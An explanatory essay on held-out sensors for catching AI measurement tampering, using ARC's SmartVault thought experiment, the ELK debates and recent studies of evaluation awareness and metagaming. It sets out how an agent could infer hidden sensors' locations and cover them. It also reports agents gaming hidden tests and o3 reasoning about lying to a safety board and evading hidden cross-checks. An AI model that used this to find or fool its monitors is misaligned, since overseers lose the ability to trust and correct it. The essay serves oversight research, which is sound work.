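# Held-Out Sensors and an AI That Can Infer Where They Are

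## The vault, the monitored camera and the hidden second sensor

A held-out sensor is an extra sensor that the overseers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system install without telling the system. It is meant to catch tampering, which means making sensors show a good outcome that has not happened. Overseers normally judge or train an AI using the readings of monitored sensors, which it presumably knows about. Only the overseers see the held-out sensor's readings, and they don't use them in training or scoring. If the AI fakes the monitored readings and leaves the held-out ones alone, the two sets disagree. The overseers cross-check them, and a mismatch is evidence of tampering.

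Such a check is needed because developers often cannot observe the outcome they want and have to train on measurements of it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model that its developers reward for passing unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. The model may sometimes force the tests to pass without doing the task. Adding tests helps only if the model does not tamper with those too, and a capable model might work out that hidden tests exist. Much of the debate over how much hiding a sensor helps has used a single thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

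### The SmartVault

The thought experiment comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and safe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and actuators, the devices that move and lock things. The right combination of actuators can stop even a very sophisticated burglar, but the diamond's owner does not know which combinations work. The owner therefore leaves the actuators to an AI and can watch the room through a camera.

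The AI's predictor takes in the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. Its planner searches through many sequences and picks the one whose forecast scores highest. The scores come from a separate model, which the developers train to imitate human evaluators who watch forecast videos and judge whether the diamond seems safe. This lets the planner score far more forecasts than people could watch.

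A person can follow some action sequences from start to finish, but many are too complicated, and evaluators can judge those only by the resulting picture. Suppose one plan locks the burglar out, another lets the diamond be taken and leaves a replica on the pedestal, and a third feeds the camera a false image. All three forecasts show a diamond on a pedestal, so the plans score the same and the planner may choose any of them. It doesn't need malice to choose a bad one, because its designers built it to find actions that lead to a good picture.

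A false picture can enter at many points between the world and the screen. In an appendix about scenes of people instead of diamonds, Christiano and colleagues note that the data may not come from the camera at all, that a working camera may be pointed at a moving picture, or that the figures in front of it may be automata. The point of entry matters a lot when adding a second camera, because a forged data feed affects only one device, while a good replica on the pedestal would look like the diamond on every camera in the room.

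One remedy would be to ask the AI whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A predictor that correctly forecasts a faked picture must somehow represent the fakery, so the ARC report considers training a "reporter", an added component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers such questions. (Getting honest answers is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.) The training answers have to come from people, who can answer reliably only about situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. One translates what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever the person would be right. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a case where they disagree. In one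 world the diamond is safe, and in another a hacked camera hides its theft. The videos are identical, so the human simulator reports a diamond both times, and only the honest translator reports the theft. A planner that relies on a human simulator therefore still has as much to gain from fooling the camera.

### More sensors, and ARC's two reservations

If the AI's answers are unreliable, the owner can try to observe more of the vault. Christiano and colleagues consider using many cameras that watch one another, which makes it hard to tamper with all of them at once, and having evaluators pay closer attention. They also count a person who visits the vault and writes up what is there as a sensor. They advise being careful and setting up many independent sensors, but they are unwilling to rely on them, for two reasons.

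The sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated AI that carries out complex plans, and if they do work, that is "at best an empirical contingency" that depends on how capable the AI is and how well the overseers chose their instruments. Even the visiting inspector offers no guarantee, because in the worst case that most concerns the ARC researchers, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. Their research method rejects any proposal if someone can describe a coherent situation where it fails, however unlikely. They defend this strictness by arguing that a safeguard that assumes AI cannot outsmart people may break down very soon after AI passes human level in important fields, without clear warning or time to build another.

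The other reservation is that an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it is in an arms race with a powerful system that searches for ways to fool people. Christiano and colleagues call this unnecessarily dangerous and unstable, and would like to remove the incentive to deceive altogether. Their objection would hold even if the owner caught every attempt at tampering, because each attempt would confirm that the system was still trying to deceive.

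Held-out sensors work only under certain conditions. That is a good reason to keep looking for better methods, but it isn't evidence that sensors fail, and it leaves open how long they would keep working and against what. The tool that might replace them is also some way off. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of the Center's researchers, reports that the hope of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons has not yet become a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Anyone who has to check an AI in the meantime will be using methods that are also conditional, and needs to know what the conditions are.

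### A second sensor on a closed circuit

John Maxwell, a winner of a prize contest that ARC held after its report, proposed keeping one of the extra sensors secret. The AI's model of the vault includes the monitored camera, S1, but not a second sensor, S2, which is on a closed-circuit system. When the AI simulates a plan that corrupts S1 while a thief takes the diamond, the plan earns full marks because the score reflects what a person looking at S1 would think. Corrupting S2 as well would not raise the simulated score, because the simulation doesn't include S2. The overseers then watch S2 in secret. If S1 shows a diamond and S2 shows an empty pedestal, their method for making the AI guard the diamond has failed.

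S2 detects a failure only after it has happened, and it does nothing to make the AI honest. John Wentworth's *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* describes a variant that would give earlier warning. The predictor forecasts both the monitored and the held-out readings, and the overseers compare the two forecasts before anyone carries out the plan. Part of the AI therefore knows about the held-out sensor, so Wentworth relies on the planner's indifference to readings that do not enter its score, rather than on secrecy as Maxwell does.

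Either way, the overseers have to know how the two sets of readings should relate when nothing is wrong. This is easy for identical cameras side by side on a ceiling but takes some thought for a camera and a microphone. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggests that the two cameras' images should match to within about a pixel.

Software testing offers a present-day parallel that shows both why comparing visible and hidden checks is useful and why the results are hard to interpret. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run one suite of tests, each checking a single feature. A second suite, which they never saw, tested the same features in combination, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately,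 while a hidden test would require both in one query. Nearly every agent scored close to full marks on the visible suite, but their scores on the hidden suite varied widely. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. One agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs.

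Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming. This goes too far, because some of their own examples, such as features that work singly but fail to share information, could simply be the result of poor engineering. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of cheating on tests, states that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does not by itself prove that a model cheated. A mismatch between two cameras pointed at the same pedestal has fewer innocent explanations, but a cracked lens would also produce one, as would a thief who had tampered with S1 without the AI's help.

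### How the secret could fail

Maxwell says the plan could break down if S2 ends up in the AI's model of the vault despite everyone's best intentions and the AI's learned score reflects what a person with access to all known sensors would think. Both conditions are necessary, because an AI that models S2 but scores outcomes only by how they look on S1 gains nothing by corrupting S2, and an AI that scores outcomes by how they look on every known sensor will still overlook any sensor missing from its model. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a system that meets both conditions, a human simulator that predicts the readings of all the sensors and answers as a person who saw them all would. It adds that an AI may be able to deduce the extra sensors with very little computation.

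S2 is meant to have no influence on the score, but Maxwell's main worry is that developers will peek at it. If they look at S2 from time to time while they are still improving the AI, and change the design when they dislike what they see, its readings begin to shape the system. Machine-learning researchers keep their final test data separate from their tuning data for the same reason. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal concludes that a held-out sensor works as a precaution only once, because a team that adjusts its AI until the mismatch goes away is selecting for systems that produce no mismatch, including systems that fool both sensors. Another commenter finds "once" too strict. They argue that a clean result counts for a little less after each failed attempt, but keeps more of its value if the team switches to a different approach after each failure, or if the held-out sensors are of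 a different kind and hard to fake. The first commenter accepts this reasoning but expects that a team allowed several attempts would make too many.

The ARC post's version of the proposal reveals information from the hidden sensors earlier than Maxwell's does. People see the held-out readings before they answer the questions that train the reporter, so that information gets into the training answers from the start. ARC's objection is therefore stronger against its own version than against Maxwell's, in which the overseers keep the readings of S2 to themselves.

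Even strict secrecy would not determine what the AI has learned to aim at. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) extend the human simulator to an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its grader would believe, whether the grader is a person or another mechanism. They prove that if the grader makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent able to act optimally under any change in its environment will be an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would err in some situation outside it, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce the simulator, because the simulator and the honest agent behave identically in training.

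The same reasoning applies to Maxwell's second condition. "What a viewer of S1 would think" and "what a viewer of every sensor would think" are the same score as long as the sensors agree, which they always do in training without tampering. Even developers who have kept S2 out of training entirely cannot tell from the AI's behavior which score it has learned. The theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is.

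### What an agent would need to defeat the check

Some tampering can fool a held-out sensor without targeting it. If an AI puts up a screen some distance in front of the monitored camera, a hidden camera nearby may film the same screen. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal expects this problem to get worse as the number of monitored sensors grows. With one monitored camera, the easiest approach is to spoof it, but with a grid of them it may be easier to make a counterfeit diamond, which would also fool the held-out cameras. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, because it can help only against an AI that would have to make a separate effort to fool the hidden sensor.

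To defeat the cross-check on purpose, an agent must know or guess where the held-out sensors are, have a reason to fool them, be able to reach them, and make all the readings agree. Roger and colleagues illustrate the last requirement with a miniature SmartVault written in code. Their vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and three measurements report on its contents: how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In one example of successful tampering, a rock as hard as a diamond produces the expected hardness reading, and separate pieces of code falsify the other two. If any of these three tricks had been left out, the readings would have conflicted. The researchers wrote the tricks by hand, so the example shows how much a consistent fake requires, but not whether an AI would manage one.

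The agent needs all four conditions to hold, so the overseers have to block only one. Finding the sensors, reaching them and keeping the readings consistent depend on ability. These should get easier as AI systems improve, and probably together, since a system that can locate a hidden camera may well be able to reach it. Having a reason to fool the camera depends more on what training has taught the system to aim for. The following sections cover these conditions, and then how far random placement and unannounced inspection can compensate for any that the overseers can't block.

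## How an agent could work out where hidden sensors are

To fool a held-out sensor on purpose, an agent has to suspect that the sensor exists and have some idea of where it is. An agent could be certain that its overseers have hidden a camera in the vault and still not know which wall it is on. Arguments about how long secrecy can last often fail to distinguish between knowing that a sensor exists and knowing where it is.

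### Ways to find out

The most direct way is to notice the device. Maxwell's S2 is on a closed circuit, which keeps its readings from the AI but doesn't hide the camera. A camera that can see the pedestal needs a clear line of sight, so a monitored camera near the pedestal may be able to see it too. The hidden camera also takes up space, draws power and gives off a little heat, and an agent that runs the building's equipment could look for these signs. The Alignment Research Center describes an AI that searches for sensors and tampers with any it finds, and considers this more realistic than its other example, in which tiny machines replace everything in the room with convincing fakes. A search that finds nothing is still useful because it lets the agent rule out possible locations. In a comment on the Center's post, Maxwell notes that an AI could learn that a supposed sensor does not exist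 by pointing a real one at the spot.

In the Alignment Research Center post, Paul Christiano suggests that an AI could also get a hint about where its overseers put the sensors by learning about their past actions. It might come across an invoice for two cameras when it knows of only one, or monitored footage of a technician carrying a ladder to the north wall. It might also get a clue if the overseers halt a plan that looked perfect on S1.

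An agent may also have read about such checks. Christiano, Maxwell and Wentworth all discussed held-out sensors on public websites, and people have written about hidden cameras for much longer. A model trained on a large part of the web has probably seen some of this. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that language models can use facts from their training text to explain what they observe later, without having that text in front of them. An agent that had read about held-out sensors might therefore be more likely to connect an unexplained cable with a hidden sensor than one that had not. General reading will not reveal where the cameras in a particular vault are, though it may reveal where people usually put them.

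Finally, an agent can ask where it would put sensors if it were in the overseers' place. Anyone who left a valuable diamond with an AI they did not fully trust would probably want a second sensor with a good view of it. A camera behind a pillar would be well hidden but useless, so the agent can rule out many places before it has looked at anything. Careful record-keeping does not help against this, because the agent doesn't need the records.

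### Christiano's counterexample

Christiano uses these possibilities to argue that a human simulator could take hidden sensors into account. In the Center's version of the proposal, the held-out readings influence the answers used to train the reporter. The AI never receives those readings, but it can predict them.

Maxwell restates the worry in symbols in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post. Let A be a sequence of actions and S1 the readings of the monitored camera. The ordinary human simulator, H1(A, S1), gives what a person would believe after seeing both. A person who also had the hidden camera's readings, S2, might believe something else, and H2(A, S1, S2) gives that belief. The AI can now fill in the missing readings with its own forecast of them, P(A, S1):

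H1′(A, S1) = H2(A, S1, P(A, S1))

H1′ needs only the inputs that the ordinary simulator had, and Christiano worries that it too would fit the training answers perfectly. If developers then train a planner to satisfy H1′, the planner does better with plans that fool both cameras. The AI is then optimizing against S2 even though the overseers have kept S2's readings secret.

How worrying this is depends on how much extra computation H1′ requires. If predicting every hidden sensor took an enormous amount, developers could hope that training would produce the honest translator because it was easier to learn. Christiano doubts that it would take much. A model that can predict what one camera will show already has to represent the room, the diamond and the thief, and predicting a second camera only requires another view of the same scene. The model must also infer that the second camera exists,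 but Christiano thinks this may take very little computation. If so, predicting all the sensors is only slightly harder than predicting one.

The AI's deduction doesn't have to be right. If it is unsure whether the vault contains a microphone, it can predict what one would have recorded and imagine giving that to the human. If there is no microphone, the imagined sounds will usually agree with the video, and the AI's answer will stay the same. Leaving out a microphone that is there could make it give the wrong answer about what the person believes. It therefore has good reason to assume too many sensors rather than too few.

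Christiano presents this as a possible failure and does not estimate how likely it is, but the argument requires only modest abilities from the AI.

### Maxwell's reply

Maxwell answers that the overseers control the data the AI gets, and that if they don't, they have already lost. They could train the SmartVault only on data from before they installed the new sensors. A policy (the learned rule the system uses to choose its actions) would then be unlikely to deliberately account for those specific sensors. The overseers could also leave information about their own past actions out of the dataset.

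The point about timing holds for a policy that is a fixed routine, but it is weaker for one that includes general skills, because an AI with such skills can keep finding things out after the installation. A burglar who has never been inside a particular bank can still look for cameras in the corners of the ceiling. Similarly, a policy of looking for cameras and covering them would work against S2 without any training data about S2.

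Leaving out past actions is also harder than deleting the installation record. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model could recover a fact that no single training document contained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on statements of the distance between known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, and they added noise to the distances. Afterward, the model could identify the place as Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. An agent trying to find S2 would have to do something similar, working out a hidden location from scattered measurements.

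The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. Overseers who remove the obvious documents may still leave enough indirect evidence for a more capable model to work out where the sensors are, and will find it hard to know when they have removed enough.

Maxwell also proposes a way to make the AI's knowledge of S2 harmless. Developers would first train a function to locate the diamond from the actions and both cameras' readings. They would stage the training scenes so that the function can succeed only if it relies on S2 over all other evidence about what is happening around S2. They would then fix the function's S2 input to a recording in which nothing interesting happens, and train the policy to satisfy the function with that input. Because the recording never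 changes, the policy would gain nothing by tampering with the real S2. Maxwell calls the idea half-baked, and it depends on the function having learned to ignore signs of trouble in its other inputs. If it worked, the agent could still deduce that S2 exists but would have no reason to fool it.

### Removing the idea of a sensor

Developers could go further and keep a whole kind of sensor out of the AI's knowledge. Maxwell raised this idea in the same comments, crediting Romeo Stevens, but the purpose there was to train a system to predict the readings of a sensor it had never heard of, given a description of how the sensor works. If it were feasible, it would also help hide sensors, because an AI that didn't know microphones existed would be unlikely to think of keeping quiet.

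Christiano accepts that removing knowledge would be a substantive change, but doubts that developers could do it to an intelligent model without harming its performance. It is hard to see how a model could know a lot about human civilization without knowing that people can build a microphone. The model could also use its remaining knowledge to work out what was missing, because a microphone is consistent with everything else it knows about physics and people, while an invisible and untouchable camera is not. A model that made cautious assumptions about what humans could know would therefore allow for a microphone, even if it had never read about one, but would ignore the impossible camera.

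Experiments on language models suggest that both of them are partly right. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training text. The stricter of their filters removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final one. The models knew little about the removed topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it.

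The filtered models' ignorance did not last once they were given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read a passage containing the answer. An AI kept ignorant of a hidden camera could likewise use an installation plan it came across while working.

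The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the training documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. The position of S2 would be such a fact, so it is a good candidate for removal. The idea that people hide cameras is a poor candidate because it turns up in detective novels, news reports and advice to shopkeepers, often in a single sentence of a text about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents throws away good data. It also cites an early language model that could produce some basic French despite seemingly having none in its training data.

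Filters make many mistakes even on narrower subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98 percent of the unwanted material, but less than half of what it removed was unwanted, and the developers lost over 8 percent of their training data. Developers can instead steer unwanted knowledge into a designated part of the network during training and then delete that part. This can work even if they have identified only half of the harmful examples, but they still have to decide what counts as harmful.

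A model can still be skilled in a subject removed from its training data if that subject overlaps with one the developers want to keep. The Chinese company Moonshot recently took data about cyberattacks out of the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while trying to preserve general coding skill. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. The test measured skill, so the result is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge, but it fits Christiano's expectation that a capable model can use the remaining data to reconstruct much of what was removed.

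*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is more encouraging for Maxwell. It tried to suppress medical knowledge actively, by alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the model then needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered text did. Medicine is a large field, so developers may be able to suppress more than single facts. But these were small models, and a system guarding a vault needs to know about sensors, though not about medicine, because part of its job is forecasting what a camera will show. At best, developers might keep it from learning about some unusual instrument.

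### What the AI can know in general and in particular

Christiano's argument therefore holds up well as it applies to the existence of hidden sensors, and Maxwell more or less concedes this. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Maxwell assumes that training can give a system generic prior knowledge, such as the meaning of English words, while withholding the details of its situation. Generic knowledge is enough to make an intelligent agent suspect a second camera, so overseers can rely on the agent never having thought of one only if it is fairly unintelligent.

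Maxwell's argument is stronger when applied to a sensor's location. If several places would give an equally good view and the overseers have left no trace of their choice, the agent cannot work out from general knowledge which one they picked. By controlling the data, the overseers can keep that choice hidden, at least until the agent finds the camera or a record of it. Maxwell describes the assumption that overseers have such control as "fairly weak". That seems right for a system that sees only the data its developers chose, but it is a strong assumption about an agent that can move around the vault and read the company's files.

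Christiano's point about assuming a sensor when in doubt is also weaker here. A reporter that imagines ten extra cameras uses only a little more computation, but an agent that wants to defeat ten possible cameras has to do something about each of them, unless a single fake would deceive them all. Uncertainty about where S2 is may therefore hinder the agent much more than the reporter.

### The plausible set

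An agent that cannot locate a sensor exactly can still decide which sites to cover. Covering a site means making sure that a sensor there would show the faked outcome. If the agent wants to be 95 percent sure that it has covered every held-out sensor, the candidate sites it must cover are its plausible set. The size of this set depends on the clues the agent has.

Suppose a vault has one hidden sensor, which is equally likely to be at any of 16 sites. With no clues, the agent has a 6.25 percent chance of finding the sensor at any given site. Covering 15 sites gives it a 93.75 percent chance of covering the sensor, so it has to cover all 16 to be certain.

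Now the agent finds a clue, perhaps an invoice for brackets, that it would be 9 times as likely to find if the sensor were on the ceiling as if it were anywhere else. By Bayes' rule, each ceiling site now has 9 times the weight of each other site. The four ceiling sites have a combined weight of 36 and the other twelve a combined weight of 12, so the probability that the sensor is on the ceiling rises from 25 percent to 36/48, or 75 percent.

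The clue hardly helps the agent. To get from 75 to 95 percent, it has to cover ten of the other twelve sites, because each adds only about 2 percentage points. That makes 14 sites in all, two fewer than it would have needed without the clue.

If the clue had been 99 times likelier with a sensor on the ceiling, the four ceiling sites would have a weight of 396 against 12. This puts the probability of a ceiling sensor at 97 percent, and the agent can ignore the rest of the vault. Values in between show how suddenly the set shrinks:

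| How many times likelier the clue is if the sensor is on the ceiling | Probability that it is on the ceiling | Sites to cover for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 25% | 16 |
| 9 | 75% | 14 |
| 20 | 87% | 12 |
| 40 | 93% | 8 |
| 57 | 95% | 4 |
| 99 | 97% | 4 |

Weak clues help the agent little because its remaining doubt about where the sensors are is spread thinly over many sites, and it has to cover most of those sites to remove the doubt. Once the doubt is smaller than the risk the agent is willing to take, it can leave all of those sites alone.

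Overseers should not take too much comfort from this, because an agent can combine clues. Two independent clues that are each 9 times as likely if there is a ceiling sensor are together 81 times as likely, which is enough to reduce the plausible set to four, even though neither clue would have seemed worth hiding on its own. Multiplying like this works only if the clues are independent. If the agent finds an invoice for ceiling brackets and then sees footage of a technician on a ladder, both may come from the same afternoon's work on a light fitting, in which case the footage adds much less than the multiplication suggests.

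The size of the set also depends on how much risk the agent will accept. An agent that accepts a one-in-four chance of missing the sensor can stop at the four ceiling sites even after the weak clue, while one that wants to be 99 percent sure needs 12 sites even after the strong clue. The worse the consequences of being caught, the more evidence an agent needs before it can narrow its attention to a few sites.

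So far the agent has been certain that there is a sensor to find. If it instead thinks there is only a 50 percent chance of one, it can leave a larger share of the likely sites uncovered for the same overall risk, and after the weak clue it needs to cover 12 sites instead of 14. It can reach its target without covering anything only if it puts the chance of any hidden sensor at 5 percent or less. If an agent that confident were wrong, the cross-check would catch it, which is what Maxwell hopes for. But an agent that has read about hidden cameras, or can imagine itself in the overseers' place, is unlikely to be that confident.

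## What current AI models infer about checks they are not told of

Current language models provide some evidence about whether an AI would suspect a hidden sensor. Researchers have measured how often these models recognize a test, read what the models write about graders they cannot see, and compared coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. None of this research involved a vault, so applying it to one requires some care.

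### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is, how its developers train and evaluate it, and what environment it is in. An agent that concludes it is being tested has inferred, without being told, that someone is probably watching what it does.

The simplest measurement is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, and the leading models of the time told the two apart well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). This is a useful baseline, but the question itself raises the possibility of a test, and nobody would ask an agent guarding a vault whether it thought there was a second camera.

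Another measure is how often a model mentions being tested without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used both measures on two successive versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. The rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Someone who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen, although it had more than tripled by the other measure.

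Voiced suspicion of being tested has not fallen steadily since then. In September 2025, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to go along with them about 13 percent of the time, much more than earlier models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card (the report that a developer publishes on a model's testing), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

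Anthropic also looks for test awareness that a model does not voice. An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of test awareness appear to connect with something the model chose to do. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares the published shares of transcripts that reach this score, which are 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In the post, cheema fairly complains that the system card's wording leaves the prevalence unclear and that the card gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

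These figures make it unsafe to assume that a leading model won't suspect a check. They are less informative about how accurate its suspicions are. A model that took every conversation for a test would detect every test, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

### Why silence is not ignorance

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model search that text for remarks about tests. The resulting rate is a lower bound, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it in the text. With closed models, outsiders often see only a summary of the reasoning, and *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, warns that such summaries may leave out remarks about tests.

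Asking the model afterward can overstate how often it suspected a test, because the question may prompt it to recognize one it had not noticed while working. The true figure for Opus 4.6 may therefore lie between 2.3 and 45.5 percent, although a model could also hide its suspicion by denying it when asked.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for evaluation awareness inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of sentences, where one sentence in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference as a probe, which measures how test-like the model's internal state is, and applied it to real conversations and to questions from an honesty test. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen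 test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. In every model, the best layer scored above 0.7.

The models rarely put this distinction into words. A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the honesty questions. The prompts that the probe scored as most test-like were barely more likely than the rest to lead to a remark about being tested, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.19. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity toward the test side, the models they tried this on mentioned being tested more often, so the internal signal and the remarks are somewhat connected.

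The probe may partly be detecting style, because real conversations and benchmark questions differ in many ways besides their purpose. But Heidari and colleagues also found the distinction in versions of the Olmo models trained only on general text, before any assistant training. This fits the idea that an AI can learn a good deal about tests just from reading.

To learn whether overseers could catch a model that recognizes a test but doesn't say so, Donnelly and colleagues built a model whose recognition they could check. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep adding the sign but to stop mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, it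 then added the sign on 99.7 percent of questions when its instructions identified it as one of those models. It mentioned in its reasoning that it was looking at a test question only 17 percent of the time, half the rate of the original model.

The researchers then used ten probes and two other families of methods to try to predict the sign, before it appeared, from the network's internal activity. None did so reliably. Donnelly and colleagues describe their setup as easy in several respects, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Overseers don't yet have a dependable way to tell from a model's internals whether it has guessed at a hidden sensor.

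Models' knowledge of tests can also affect their behavior when they don't mention it. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), whose work Donnelly and colleagues summarize, trained models on documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then behaved differently on tests, apparently more safely, even when they voiced no awareness of being tested. Anthropic found a similar effect in Sonnet 4.5, Transformer reports. When its researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of tests accounted for only part of its good conduct.

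An agent that had read about held-out sensors might therefore take them into account without writing the thought down. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers it possible that its models understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Guessing at hidden graders

Recognizing a test is only loosely related to suspecting a held-out sensor. The second camera keeps running after the tests are over, so an agent can correctly conclude that the vault and the diamond are real and still be under observation. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, published by the AI company OpenAI in March 2026, describes a broader idea than test recognition, which it calls "metagaming". The term comes from tabletop games, where it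 means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In a model, it means reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario as presented. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and without being right about who is checking.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one stage of its reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. This stage aimed only to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. The tests included scenarios from the safety lab Apollo Research that check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of samples in which o3 remarked on being in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage of training included no such scenarios. On tests of engineering skill, that share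 stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. In at least one scenario, it increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase there was not simply a result of the model writing more.

Some of the transcripts contain guesses much like those an agent would need to make about S2. In one scenario, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it gets later. It then has to send a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrade if the model seems too eager for power. In one run, the model reasoned that it could lie because the board could not check the copy. Then it considered that some "hidden evaluation" might cross-check the two sets of answers and penalize any change.

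Another scenario gives the model an impossible coding task to test whether it will claim success anyway. The model reasoned about what hidden tests might run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch the method it had used to get around the requirements. In a third scenario, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. In its private reasoning, the model considered using code anyway, but decided against it because running the code would leave a trace that others could see. A vault agent would have to do the same kind of reasoning to work out which of its actions a camera could record.

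As training went on, o3 also searched its working environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. Of the behaviors in these experiments, this is the closest to an agent looking around a room for cameras, though a program's files are much easier to search than a building.

The model's guesses were often muddled. It used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and it used the name of one research group, Redwood, for nearly anything related to AI safety. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also point out that a model can correctly recognize an alignment test and still be wrong about which behavior the test rewards. In the survey scenario, the model wrote about oversight more and more during training, but its rate of misconduct ended up close to where it had started, so a model that thinks of a hidden check may not behave differently because of it.

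How much o3 reasoned about oversight also depended on its incentives. In a question-answering test, its evaluation awareness increased over training when the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. There was no such increase when they said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment, which left the model no reason to do badly on purpose. A vault agent with nothing to gain from fooling a second camera might similarly spend little effort reasoning about whether there is one.

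OpenAI later trained o3 to behave as intended, which had mixed effects on metagaming. Between the late stage of capability training and the released model, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent of samples on the impossible coding task, and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in the question-answering test. On a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well on this test for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its other reasons.

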